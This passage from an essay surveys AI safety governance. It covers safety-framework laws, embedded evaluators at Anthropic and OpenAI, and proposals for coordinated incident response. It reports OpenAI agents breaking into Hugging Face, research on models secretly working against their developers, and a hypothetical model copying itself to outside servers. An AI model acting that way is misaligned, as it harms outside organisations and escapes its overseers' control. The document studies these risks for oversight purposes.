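Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says New York law already requires publishing a framework, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the requirement won't take effect for a few more weeks.

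These laws make it harder to abandon a promise quietly. In California, a lab that breaks its own framework breaks the law, and one that changes the framework must publish its reasons. But the lab also decides what goes into the framework, so the legally safest course is to promise little there and put anything ambitious in a separate list of goals. Mowshowitz wondered whether this was why Anthropic calls the targets on its roadmap goals instead of commitments.

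The laws contain much less about readiness. California requires a lab to describe how it would identify and respond to a critical safety incident, but a lab can meet this requirement with a well-written page. None of the three sets of rules appears to require a timed drill or a minimum number of responders. The EU code calls for lighter tests at set points during a model's development, but these assess the model rather than the people who would have to contain it.

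California's deadline also runs from when a lab discovers an incident, so a lab that is slow to understand its own alerts can still meet it. More than three weeks passed between OpenAI's June alert and its discovery of what the agents had done to Hugging Face. It's unclear whether that break-in would count as a critical incident in California, where the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers.

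The fines are small for companies of this size. The free use of one model that Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners was worth a hundred times California's maximum fine. A public finding that a lab had broken its own safety policy would probably hurt the lab more than the fine would.

The EU code comes closest to combining the two approaches. It requires a lab to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and to estimate when its models will reach it, so that the authorities can prepare. The forecasts of 2026 were often wrong, but officials can at least start hiring if they know that a lab expects to reach a dangerous level next spring.

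### Evaluators inside the labs

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier. They would also need to know whether the company's monitors cover all its systems and how its staff respond to worrying behaviour. In September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

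Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Accenture's position is awkward because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Each firm expects to put at least $1 billion into this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

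OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. The nonprofit Transluce has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning and probably test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study what happens inside models during training.

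Critics think this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

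The terms for publication are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe its own limits as essential to the agreement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

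Fuller access doesn't solve the problem of secrecy either. On November 27, a committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the basis for its redactions in METR's report on the company's pace of research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the redacted information could help other AI developers and that even the committee couldn't have it. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public can therefore rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but it still can't fully check that judgement.

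None of the assessments at OpenAI appears to measure how fast staff respond to an alarm. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises a more basic worry, that such work may not have much effect if companies give the findings little weight when they decide what to build. Neither lab has announced that an evaluator can stop any of its work.

### Nobody in charge between the labs

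The discussion so far has covered one lab at a time. Mengesha mainly argues that safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Suppose a model copies itself to outside servers but then does nothing very capable. The lab has a policy for its own systems. But it's unclear who would tell the cloud companies, what they would search for, or who would decide that the danger was over, and the people involved might never have talked to each other before.

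Mengesha thinks this gap will persist because everyone benefits from a well-coordinated response while a few companies pay for it. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. In laboratory games about climate change, groups that knew where the catastrophic threshold lay often contributed enough to avoid it, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, and labs know even less than those players did about where their thresholds lie.

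The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and each organisation would file the conditions under which it would act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the filings to find gaps, such as two companies that each expect the other to go first. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when the conditions it had filed were met.

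Mengesha lists several ways a registry could fail. Companies may file plans they can't carry out or mistake a filed plan for real preparation, and a lab might lobby to keep embarrassing scenarios out. Exercises would catch some of these problems. Rivals won't tell each other everything, so the details might have to stay with the authority. Mengesha argues for trying a registry but tests none of this, so the paper provides no evidence that one works.

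China's Emergency Response Law, as Zhang and colleagues explain, has four phases: officials try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for early signs, contain the damage, and then rebuild. In February 2025, the government added AI security to its national emergency plan, which also covers earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity.

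Zhang and colleagues find that the labs' safety policies fit the first two phases. They recommend that China require such policies, because its current rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security. For the later phases, they suggest investigations that don't assign blame and regular exercises based on past incidents. They compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, whereas Mengesha asks for measures to use once an emergency has begun.

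China's framework at least assigns the government a role in the response in advance. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. That was a modest success with a fairly mild problem. A written framework also doesn't guarantee openness. One survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

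### Is this just more planning?

A registry or a shared protocol is arguably itself a form of long-range planning. Somebody has to choose the scenarios, competitors have to agree on the terms, and a legislature may have to create the authority. This could take years, and the scenario library could still omit the emergency that occurs. Mengesha admits this omission is possible, although the paper criticises plans that depend on accurate forecasts.

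The reply is correct, but it is a weak objection because long-range planning doesn't have to depend on predicting the specific emergency. South Korea planned its emergency approval of virus tests without knowing which virus would come. A lab can likewise agree to a common severity scale for AI incidents, or keep a list of people who can be reached at night, without knowing what the incident will be. Scenarios are the part of a plan most likely to be wrong, but they are mainly used in exercises, where a wrong guess does little harm.

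Labs can also act before the slow parts are finished. Two companies could agree within a week that whenever anyone reports a break-in by an unknown AI agent, each will check within 24 hours whether the agent was its own. Hugging Face announced its break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20. The check would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI might have made the connection about three days sooner, while its agents were still running.
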